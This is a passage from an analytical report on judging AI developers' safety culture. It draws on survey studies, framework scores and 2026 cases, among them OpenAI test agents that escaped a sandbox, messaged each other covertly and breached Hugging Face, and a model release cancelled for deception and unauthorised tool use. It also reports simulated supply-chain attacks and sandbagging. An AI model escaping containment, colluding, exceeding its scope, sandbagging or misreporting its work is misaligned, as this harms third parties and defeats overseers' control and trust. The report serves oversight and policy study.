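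Other research supports this. Morrow and colleagues summarise three meta-analyses, which pool results from many studies, including one by Christian and colleagues from 2009. The correlations between survey scores and accidents or injuries ranged from −0.22 to −0.39. Correlations with safe behaviour were stronger, at 0.43 to 0.61, but workers reported that behaviour themselves, and someone who overstates how safe their workplace is may also overstate how safely they work. Studies that followed workplaces over time had mixed results. In a five-year study by Neal and Griffin, safe behaviour predicted the next year's accident rate but the survey score did not.

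These correlations are real but modest. Suppose that survey scores and safety records both follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.3 between good scores and good records. Of 100 plants with above-average scores, about 60 would have above-average records. An examiner would learn more from such a survey than from the written policy in the earlier invented example, but much less than from the costly delay. With about 40 exceptions in every 100, we should expect an occasional case like Snorre A, so Antonsen's case is compatible with the nuclear study.

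The premise that culture shows *only* in choices that require sacrifice is therefore too strong. People at the 63 plants answered questions about ordinary working life, and their answers gave some indication of the plants' records the following year. But those records consist mostly of small, frequent problems. Serious nuclear accidents are too rare to correlate with survey answers, and someone examining an AI developer would worry about rare, serious events.

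The choice of questions also matters. Nearly everybody agreed with a group of statements about personal responsibility, such as "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns" (the average was 6.5 out of 7), and the answers were unrelated to most measures of performance. Another group asked whether people at the plant actually question things and report problems. Its correlation with the next year's allegations was −0.48, the strongest in the study. So it seems more useful to ask workers what happens around them than what they believe.

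This makes the survey a weaker answer to the challenge. A worker who says that safety takes priority over production is presumably remembering times when the two conflicted. The survey collects many people's memories of choices, most of them small, and its best questions are useful because people have already made such choices.

### Scoring what developers have written

Anyone examining AI developers has no record of staff surveys like the nuclear one, but does have the developers' safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored those of twelve companies. The study was published in December 2025 and revised in March 2026. SaferAI, the organisation that produced it, also helped write one of the twelve frameworks, that of the Emirati company G42.

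The researchers scored each of the twelve companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, making 780 scores in total. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, covering how a company identifies risks, analyses them, treats them and governs the work. One criterion is whether the framework states the maximum risk the company will accept in each area of danger. A framework that never mentions the subject gets 0%, one that covers it partially gets 25%, and an exemplary one gets 100%. Wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored governance, and two more checked all the scores for consistency.

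The scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33% and G42 at 24%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. Stelling and colleagues say that low scores may be natural in such a young field, since they were measuring companies against industries with decades of practice. Anthropic has since replaced the policy they scored with a new version, published in February 2026.

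Only a few of the criteria are about culture, and scores on them vary widely. Nine of the twelve frameworks got 10% or less for risk culture. The 75% mentioned earlier went to NVIDIA, whose framework also promises regular safety drills. Anthropic's framework got 90% on whether staff can speak up, partly for anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation, while eight frameworks got 10% or less. xAI got 50% for leadership's commitment to managing risk, partly for a statement any company could make, that it "seriously considers safety and security while developing and advancing AI models".

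The scores on decisions are more useful to an examiner. Nine frameworks got at least 50% for describing how the company decides whether to go ahead with a model. None got more than 50% for a commitment to stop development if its safeguards prove inadequate, and most got 25% or less. All twelve got 0% for promising not to interfere with the findings of outside evaluators. Readers often cannot tell who has the final say over a release. An examiner can establish all this without any test results. This matters because a company that has not written down who can stop a release may have to work that out when somebody wants to stop one.

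The researchers explain most of the study's limits. They scored whether a commitment is present, not its quality. A company can earn marks for a danger threshold set too high to catch anything, or for hiring auditors who lack the skill or independence to find fault. A company with good safety practices but a thin document will score badly. The ranking also depends on the decision to read only the frameworks. Meta came slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, at 21% to 20%, but on AI Lab Watch, a scorecard based on a wider range of evidence, Google DeepMind scored 20% and Meta 5%.

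The study's scores would be easy to game. The researchers calculated that a company adopting the best provision any of the twelve had written for each criterion would score 51%, almost three times the median, and 75% for governance alone. They present this as good news, since it means that better commitments are feasible. But a company could get the same score by copying its rivals' best paragraphs without changing anything it does, and it would have a strong reason to do so if a licence depended on the score.

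Copying would still carry some risk, however, because others can check whether a company has kept a specific promise. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though what counts as a violation is still unclear. A document full of "may" and "as appropriate" gives others very little to check, so a high score may be best understood as a measure of how much a company has given them to check.

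### Grok 4 and a promise to publish

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, provides a case where outsiders could check. It released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer normally reports a model's test results and safeguards. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. They also note that a draft of the framework contained specific capability thresholds, that Grok 4's results on hacking tests exceeded them, and that the final version, published in August 2025, no longer included them.

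xAI did publish a model card for Grok 4 that same August, about six weeks after the release. That makes the episode look more like a promise kept late than a promise abandoned. Six weeks is still a long time for a document whose purpose is to let outsiders judge a model that people are already using.

The missing thresholds are harder to interpret. xAI may have dropped them because its new model had crossed them, or because it decided they were badly designed, which would be a reasonable conclusion about a draft. Its public documents don't show which. An examiner would want to know who proposed the change, when, and whether they had already seen Grok 4's results, all of which is evidence about how xAI handles evaluation results.

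xAI's framework scored 75% for its commitment to disclose risk assessments publicly, level with OpenAI and Anthropic and among the best in the study, although its overall score was 16%. This was one of the few commitments that the public could compare with xAI's actions, and those actions fell short. An examiner who relied on the document would have rated xAI highly on it.

The case also counts a little against the challenge. Publishing a model card is a routine duty, and people could notice that the card was missing without reading the test results. An examiner could collect many similar facts, such as whether a company publishes its reports on time or holds the safety drills it promised. But a missed deadline, like a missing safety policy, mostly helps identify careless firms.

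### Asking the staff in confidence

A regulator could instead run a staff survey itself and keep the answers from the employer. Norway's offshore regulator already runs one with unions and industry associations. According to Petroleum Safety Authority Norway's *Infoskriv om RNNP spørreskjemaundersøkelse* (2017), everyone who goes to an offshore facility during the survey period gets an invitation, and nearly 8,600 people responded in 2015. The regulator uses the results to compare groups of workers, follow changes over time and find where action is needed.

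People can be surprisingly frank with a regulator. The Norwegian news site News in English reported on another of the authority's surveys, in which offshore workers were so self-critical that a member of parliament contrasted their answers with the confidence of the industry and some politicians. The answers indicated that some operations had begun without risk analyses.

Running the survey this way would deal with several forms of gaming. The employer could not choose who answers, and could not punish a critical team if it never saw that team's answers. *Can Survey Measures Predict Key Performance Indicators of Safety?* describes a similar safeguard against misuse at a Norwegian shipping company. The company knew which code belonged to which ship but never received the completed forms, which went to researchers who did not know the ships' names. A regulator could also make sure that ordinary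 staff are well represented. *I Asked 30,000 People in the Nuclear Industry About Safety Culture* reports that managers almost always viewed the culture more positively than the people they managed, so an examiner who interviews only executives should expect a flattering answer even when all of them are honest.

Confidentiality does not correct sincere overconfidence, though. The Dutch helicopter crews had no obvious way to game their survey, because the wording did not reveal which answer was best, yet they still described a better squadron than the investigators found. Employees may also have their own reasons to protect the company, even when their names are not on the form. For example, those who own shares would lose money if the company lost its licence.

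Small teams are also hard to survey. Morrow and colleagues tried to get at least 30 responses from each site. The team that tests an AI model for dangerous capabilities may be much smaller than that, yet its members' answers matter most. If the regulator reports their answers separately, the company may be able to guess who said what. If the regulator combines them with the answers of 2,000 engineers and salespeople, they will barely affect the average. The same problem applies to the few executives who decide on a release.

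There are also too few frontier developers to test whether a safety culture survey works on them. With 63 nuclear plants, a correlation of about 0.25 is statistically significant by the usual test, but with twelve companies it would have to reach about 0.58, and no correlation in the nuclear study was that strong. A study of 13 offshore installations had the same problem, finding correlations in the expected direction that were too weak to be significant. An AI regulator would have to rely on evidence about surveys from other industries and hope that it applies to AI developers.

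Regulators with more experience combine surveys with other evidence. In *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Oversight of Safety Culture* (Morrow, Thompson and colleagues, 2014), the NRC's staff outline a system that also uses inspection findings and trends in the allegations it receives. If inspectors trace at least four findings to the same underlying weakness within twelve months, the NRC considers whether the plant is doing enough about it. Norway's rail regulator went further. In 2009 it gave the national rail administration a three-year safety authorisation on condition that the administration improve its safety management, including its culture (Rolfsen, 2017, *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture*). An outside firm assessed the culture at the start and was to do so again a year and a half later. A licence can therefore depend partly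 on culture without a test of any product, at least where the regulator is willing to keep checking whether anything has changed.

A confidential survey of an AI developer's staff would probably work best if it asked about events. The nuclear results suggest that asking respondents whether safety is important to them would reveal little. It would be better to ask whether, in the past year, anyone on their team had reported a test result that gave a reason to delay a release, and what happened next. Staff could answer without revealing any scores, if their contracts allowed it. But the regulator would then be collecting evidence of how the company handles evaluation results, from people who saw the decision being made. Staff at a company where nobody had reported such a result would have no decision to describe.

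## A warning judged not to need action: OpenAI and the Hugging Face breach, June to August 2026

On 27 June 2026, OpenAI staff had to decide whether to stop a test of how well the company's models could hack, after a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. The staff on call advised that the test could continue. Two weeks later, models taking the same test broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI has since published much of the sequence of decisions, so outsiders can ask which of the company's failings an examiner could have found beforehand.

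### What staff knew and what they did

The test, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, a model must exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. OpenAI turns off some of its usual safeguards for this test to measure the most a model can do, and relies on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to keep the models off the internet. It ran many copies of the models as agents, which worked on separate tasks without human direction. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and the test's creators think some have no solution. Agents that got stuck found flaws in a software service inside the test environment, reached the internet through it, and got into Hugging Face's systems with the help of login details that people had left exposed online. Most of these agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

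The agents also used that service to leave messages for each other, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Staff found this message board well before the break-in. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI gives the following sequence of events.

| Date | What staff had in front of them | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | An internal team noticed, but the leaders who handled the July incident did not know of the board |
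| 27 June | An alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents using the board and moving through the network | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5–6 July | After the service crashed, signs that agents had taken administrator control of it | Responders took the service offline, rebuilt it and blocked the route they knew about |
| 7 July | The rebuilt service | Hacking tests resumed |
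| 17 July | Hugging Face's announcement, the day before, of a break-in by an unknown attacker | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A new alert about unusual use of credentials | Responders began stopping the test about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Evidence linking OpenAI's agents to the break-in | OpenAI told Hugging Face and blocked the test completely |
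| 21 July | The same evidence | OpenAI publicly named its own models as the cause |

On-call staff investigated the June alert and learned much of what was happening, including that the agents had a message board. A week later, staff had come across the board at least twice, but OpenAI writes that neither the board nor its significance was "apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response".

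Stopping the test on 27 June might not have saved Hugging Face. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further than OpenAI did. In its technical report, OpenAI wrote only that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its summary published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), uses "should have" instead. An earlier response could still have failed. When responders acted in July, agents got back onto the internet through a different flaw less than two days after the rebuilt service went online. The responders had fixed one flaw without knowing how many agents were looking for others, or that the agents were helping each other.

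The observation in late May may have been the better opportunity. OpenAI was training the research model during the weeks the board and the internet access existed. It later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing systems they were not supposed to touch, and that the probing became more common during one training run. If the right researchers had heard about it in May, they could have corrected the training instead of just repairing the sandbox.

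### Who could have stopped the test

OpenAI's account leaves it unclear who had that authority. The on-call staff "advised", but OpenAI does not identify who received the advice, who could have overruled it, or who approved the restart on 7 July. OpenAI promises to "clarify decision rights for misalignment incidents", meaning cases in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. In the summary, it also promises clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. These promises suggest that the rules were not clear in June.

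OpenAI had a safety framework, an incident response plan, an internal group of safety leaders who assess models and safeguards, and a board-level Safety and Security Committee. An examiner who looked only at these formal structures in June would have given the company's governance a good rating. OpenAI's account mentions the group and the committee only in describing what happened after the breach came to light.

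### The training pause and the new rules

News reports differ on when OpenAI first paused training. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates the first halt to July, while ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) treats the pause as new on 18 August. Both dates have a basis, because OpenAI stopped different things at different times. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that "immediately following" the incident, the company first stopped running its most advanced models wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. On 25 July it halted all training and use of the research model responsible and models derived from it.

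The pause that made headlines was a third step. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It disclosed this on 18 August without giving a start date, but it described the two weeks as already over, so they must have begun by 4 August. The first halt to any training came in July, before this wider pause. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August.

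OpenAI had never before paused development over safety concerns, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI writes that the slowdown came with "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. According to the challenge to governance-based licensing, this sort of sacrifice reveals a firm's culture.

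But it is hard to tell what OpenAI was responding to. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after testing its forthcoming model Astra, it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability. Forlini reports that OpenAI's framework committed it to pausing development at that level. If the two-week pause began by 4 August, however, it began before OpenAI reached that conclusion. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but on 26 August it listed delayed training runs among its responses to the incident. To decide whether OpenAI had kept a written promise or reacted to a scandal, an examiner would need to know who ordered the pause, on what day, and whether they had already seen early results from Astra.

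OpenAI also decided to rewrite the framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company considers the original, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack on their own. OpenAI wants the new version to cover training as well as release, which matters here because the model that led the attack was not about to be released.

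In June, the on-call staff apparently needed a reason to stop the test. One of the August rules reverses this for the most severe alerts. Responders are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. eWeek describes an immediate halt, but OpenAI's own wording leaves the decision to people, and fully automatic shutdown is still a goal. The June responders had confirmed the activity behind the alert, so under the new rule they would have been expected to pause, provided that someone had classed the alert as severe. However, Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the security upgrades had proved insufficient by September.

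### What the outside reviewers could see

At OpenAI's request, two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company. According to their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 joined the attack. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) had written that the models broke in to obtain the test's solutions, but METR found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers. They mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they wrongly believed it would check whether they had cheated.

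The review contains almost nothing about OpenAI's staff. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the period under review as 7 to 13 July. OpenAI had formally set it at 26 June to 13 July, but almost everything the reviewers read dated from 7 July or later, and they saw only one agent's record from before the rebuild. The June alert fell within the agreed dates, but the seven agreed questions were about the models, their instructions and their behaviour, not the alert. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes were out of scope. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check it. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of the decisions of 27 June and 7 July.

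The terms also limited the reviewers' independence. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free computing, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the text notes it. In a footnote, the reviewers say they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. They had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and could not rule out that the model had misled them.

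OpenAI deserves some credit for the access it gave. It had planned a two-day visit, but invited the reviewers back twice and gave them much more data after they pointed out gaps in what they had seen. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, nonetheless call the limits of the investigation "terrifying". A reader commenting on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* wanted reviewers to have the same access as American air-crash investigators, required by law if companies will not grant it. Investigators with that access would presumably start by interviewing the people who were on shift.

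Forlini lists several things missing from OpenAI's own report, including the exact prompt it gave the agents, code from its systems, and the examples of agents' messages that its staff had shown at a security conference. Some of this is available elsewhere, since OpenAI quoted messages in its summary and METR reports that OpenAI instructed agents to use only the intended flaw. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, notes that the report contains essentially no reasoning by OpenAI's employees, which is a more serious omission for judging the company's culture.

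### What an inspector could have found in May

That omission supports the claim that an examiner needs to see how a firm handles worrying results. Nobody could have predicted from the policies and organisation charts available in May how a particular shift would weigh a real but ambiguous alert a month later. A more cautious shift might have stopped the test under the same written plan. Outsiders still cannot tell why the staff let it run. They may have made the understandable mistake of assuming that a hacking test was bound to set off security alarms, or they may have been reluctant to waste an expensive run, which would be a worse sign. To find out, an examiner would have to interview them or read their messages to each other from that day.

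The case against the claim is also strong, because much of what went wrong was organisational. An inspector who visited in May and looked only at structural evidence could have asked who was allowed to stop a test on a Saturday, the day the June alert came. The inspector could also have asked whether the incident plan covered models that misbehave during tests and listed the behaviours that staff must report upwards. OpenAI was still developing such a list in August.

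The inspector could also have compared the list of tests with the list of monitoring tools and seen, without any evaluation result, that the most aggressive hacking tests had less monitoring than ordinary office coding. OpenAI used tools that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune that keeping close track of agents' logs is "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had by then used the incident to make its monitor better at recognising this behaviour.

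These gaps may even be evidence about the company's culture. If a company has not decided who can stop a test, it may not have seriously considered that it might need to stop one. The examiner could draw that inference without waiting for a worrying result.

However, the inspection would have been more useful for ordering repairs than for grading the firm. The scores by Stelling and colleagues showed that the industry's published frameworks often leave the authority to stop unclear. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* notes that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed, in the weeks after the attack, that their models had hacked real systems during testing. If an inspector had found similar gaps at every developer in May, the findings would have justified the same orders for all of them but would not have shown which developer was likely to dismiss a warning.

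A drill might have shown more. An inspector could trigger a realistic alert without notice and record who hears about it, how soon, and whether anybody stops the run. Staff who believed the alert would expect stopping to delay their work, so their choice would be evidence of how they would handle a real one. The inspector would have to know the tests well enough to make the alert believable, and companies would probably learn to recognise the exercise after a few rounds. But regular drills would provide evidence of how a company handles worrying results without a model having to misbehave first, which would help because genuine cases are rare.

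### Whether the alert was an evaluation result

The June alert was a worrying result, since it gave staff a reason to stop, but it was less obviously a result of the evaluation. ExploitGym measures how many tasks a model can solve. The alert came from a network security monitoring tool, and it would have looked much the same if a human intruder had caused it.

In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI writes that it too "initially understood the Hugging Face incident primarily as a security issue" and only later as a case of models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. This classification probably affected who heard about the alert. A security team that sees a break-in looks for the security hole and closes it, as OpenAI's responders did on 5 and 6 July. People who study model behaviour would have asked why the agents were working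 together and whether training had taught them to.

If the alert was an ordinary security event, the challenge to governance-based licensing is somewhat weaker. Banks and hospitals keep logs of security incidents, and auditors read them without any knowledge of AI. An examiner could judge an AI developer's discipline from the same kind of log, so the licence would not depend on evaluations.

An examiner would have needed to understand how the test worked as well as read the record of the decision. The task in ExploitGym is to hack, so someone reading the log would have to know what the test allowed before deciding whether a scan of the network was out of bounds. The agents' instructions limited them to one flaw in one target, and the sandbox was supposed to keep them apart, so the activity on 27 June was plainly out of bounds. The examiner would not have needed the model's score, because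 the number of tasks it solved makes no difference to whether staff should have stopped it.

In Astra's case, by contrast, the evidence came from capability evaluations, and the framework had a threshold for it. OpenAI drew its conclusion within days of the tests and told the public almost immediately. The events of July may have made it more alert in August. Even so, the Astra warning fitted a written category and quickly reached the top of the company, whereas the earlier warning fitted none and stayed with the people on shift. This supports the view that written rules matter, since they seem to have determined which warnings OpenAI's leaders heard about.

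### Hindsight, and candour after exposure

Everyone who now judges the decision of 27 June knows what happened two weeks later, and that knowledge makes the warning look clearer than it may have been. The investigators of the Snorre A blowout had the same problem. A fair judgement would have to consider the other alerts from the same months, including those that staff dismissed and that came to nothing, but OpenAI's account gives no figure for these. If staff had rightly dismissed hundreds of similar alarms, the June decision was a routine one that turned out badly. The decision is much harder to excuse if this was the only alarm that led responders to agents secretly exchanging messages. An examiner with access to the full log could find out which was the case, even in a year when nothing had gone wrong.

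OpenAI's openness afterwards is weaker evidence of a good culture than it appears. Hugging Face had announced the break-in before OpenAI knew it was responsible. When the two companies compared notes on 20 July, Hugging Face had already found the address of an OpenAI server in its own records, so OpenAI could not have hidden its role without Hugging Face's cooperation. A careless firm would probably have admitted responsibility too. Security researcher Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI's announcement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*.

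Pressure on OpenAI for more detail then grew. Its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions at a round table on 23 July, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Two days later, Delangue publicly asked for "radical transparency", as ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports. Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) contrasts the 23 pages Hugging Face had published on the attack by the end of July with the seven bullet points OpenAI had added to its first statement. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in the week of its full report.

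The contents of that report are better evidence than the fact that OpenAI published it. Hugging Face's records could not have revealed what an OpenAI team saw in late May or what the on-call staff advised in June. OpenAI volunteered both facts, although they were embarrassing and might help someone suing the company. A firm that cared only about its reputation could have begun its account with the events of 8 July. The subpoena complicates this, because a company that expects investigators to find a damaging fact has a reason to publish it first. But most of the work on the report must have been done before the subpoena.

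All of this candour came after the incident had drawn public attention. In late May, when nobody outside the company was asking questions, staff could easily have passed the news up, but the leaders who ran the response in July still had not heard it.

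## A release called off: OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

On Monday 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In June, a warning had gone no further than the staff on shift. This time a worrying result reached the people who decide on releases, and OpenAI says they cancelled the launch because of it. If culture shows in what a developer gives up in response to test results, this is a strong example. But OpenAI published no figures, so outsiders don't know how far the model fell short or what standard it had to meet.

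OpenAI said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model went beyond its assigned tasks without checking back and was deceptive. Jain also said it had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations covering these problems, as Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. The Wall Street Journal report that broke the news, as summarised by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, said the model tried to hide what it had and had not done, and used outside tools and services without permission.

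Three days earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its latest models for the second time since July. The Korea Herald's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026) reports that the pause came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites during the summer. At the Department of Education, agents found developer keys for government data, though they gathered only public information. In another case, agents went beyond their instructions when they took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. OpenAI promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". An examiner would struggle to check that promise because it sets no measurable condition.

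### The model OpenAI had just shipped

OpenAI had released the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, 25 days before it confirmed the cancellation. That release makes a good comparison because OpenAI had to judge both models on much the same questions within a month. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, called GPT-6 Astra "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol", meaning that it more reliably did what people intended. Sol was one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack.

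On OpenAI's own tests, reported in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra improved on Sol in both of the areas where GPT-6.1 later failed. For one test, OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted a second copy of the answer in nearby infrastructure, where a model could get it only by attacking something outside its assignment. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted targets in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, and a monitor flagged seriously misaligned behaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. In coding tasks chosen to tempt a model into misreporting its work, Sol misreported four times as often as Astra.

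The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ranked the two in the opposite order. It looked for supply-chain attacks, in which a hacker plants malicious code in software that the target uses. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 scenarios, written by an AI model, in which the model under test takes a difficult hacking exam. The instructions list the networks that are in scope. The internet is not on the list, but it appears to be reachable by accident. In most scenarios, the model starts with a summary of its earlier attempts, all of which failed. Other AI models simulate everything the model interacts with, including the volunteers who maintain the software, so it cannot harm anyone. The institute ran each scenario five times.

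In a typical attack, Astra found that its target used a piece of open-source software and wrote malicious code for it. It then began creating a false identity and asking the maintainer to accept the code. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, reports that Astra tried to deliver the code in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. GPT-5.5, an older model, never did so on a smaller set of scenarios.

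These rates do not predict how often the public version would attack anyone. The institute had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block such behaviour, and Souly and colleagues think they would probably have stopped much of it. Astra also often suspected that its surroundings were simulated, and may have attacked partly for that reason. This is only limited reassurance, because models from other developers have wrongly concluded that real systems were simulated, and then attacked them. When the institute added the clearer instruction "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to the ten scenarios most likely to provoke an attack, attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. However, some runs hit the time limit while Astra was still trying to create its false identity, so a longer test might have produced higher rates.

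One finding is hard to score. Astra attacked most often, but in those ten scenarios it also asked for permission in 82% of runs, while Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. It always got the same automated reply, telling it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated that as a yes.

### What OpenAI knew before the release

OpenAI knew about the simulated attacks when it released GPT-6 Astra. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) states that the testing preceded the public release, and OpenAI's launch-day system card includes a section on it. The card reports an earlier result, in which attacks occurred in 60 of 499 runs (12%) and fell to 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly.

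The 29.2% figure became public on 28 September, the day of the cancellation. By then the institute had made its simulations more realistic, which may explain part of the increase. It is unclear whether OpenAI had seen the higher figure before the launch. The card's section on the UK test gives no rate for Sol, so a reader in early September could not have known that Astra had done worse than its predecessor.

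The prominence OpenAI gave each result also matters. Gooding, writing for the security vendor Socket, points out in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the launch announcement left out the UK findings. The announcement included the comparison that favoured Astra, in which Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Readers had to open the system card to find the rest.

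Releasing Astra was not necessarily careless. Customers got the model with its filters on, and OpenAI extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all outside use of the model with tools. The institute had found no sabotage when Astra helped with AI safety research. But another outside tester, Apollo Research, had only three days to test the model, and at the highest reasoning setting Astra mentioned in about half of its samples that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour under these conditions were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

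An examiner would want to know why filters and monitoring were enough for GPT-6 but not for GPT-6.1. One plausible explanation is that a filter against hacking does not stop a model from lying to its user about what it has done. Another is that OpenAI raised its release standards during September. The examiner could tell which is right by comparing the dated release criteria for the two models.

### An absolute bar or a relative one

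The reason Jain gave was a comparison with the previous model, although "the bar" suggests a fixed level. OpenAI had made a similar argument for deploying GPT-6 Astra. Its tests showed that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's, a worrying result in itself. But OpenAI wrote in the card that Astra was more likely than Sol to respect restrictions, and that such findings "make us confident in still deploying this model".

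A rule of "no worse than the last model" can let models get gradually worse. Suppose a model exceeds its authorised scope in 4% of test runs, and the firm approves any successor that is at most one percentage point worse, because smaller differences might be noise. After five releases the rate could be 9%, and every model would have passed. A fixed limit of 6% would have stopped the third release. The relative rule can also be stricter than a fixed limit. If the last model exceeded its scope in 0.5% of runs and the firm allows no increase, a new model at 1% fails, even if 1% would be safe. GPT-6.1 might therefore have been dangerous, or it might have been fairly good but worse than its predecessor.

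The relative rule also depends on which tests count. GPT-6 Astra passes easily on OpenAI's planted-target test and fails badly on the UK one, although both test whether a model that is stuck on a hacking task will go outside the task's scope. A firm that chooses the tests after seeing the scores can nearly always find a favourable comparison.

GPT-6 Astra, the previous model, may also be worse than OpenAI believed when it set the standard. In November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that the model had underperformed on safety research tasks without disclosing it, and that OpenAI's monitors had mostly missed this. (Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) A successor that matched GPT-6 Astra's known scores could have the same hidden fault.

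OpenAI released the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI reported that its alignment scores were close to GPT-6 Astra's and that it took fewer improper actions, but more often failed to mention obstacles it had met in its work. That last result is awkward because honest reporting was one of the two areas where GPT-6.1 had fallen short. Since OpenAI released the model anyway, its standard cannot have been "no worse on any test". OpenAI may weigh all the tests together, tolerate small declines, or regard leaving out an obstacle as less serious than lying about an action. Any of these rules would be defensible, but the public cannot tell which one OpenAI used.

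Holding a new model to an old model's rate of misbehaviour also fails to account for differences in capability. A model that misbehaves as often as its predecessor but hacks better can do more damage, so the risk can rise while the alignment scores stay level. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the UK institute found GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in all 12 attempts. The quickest attempt took just over five hours and an estimated $50 of computing. The conditions favoured the model, since its safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave it a head start.

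### Why OpenAI might have cancelled

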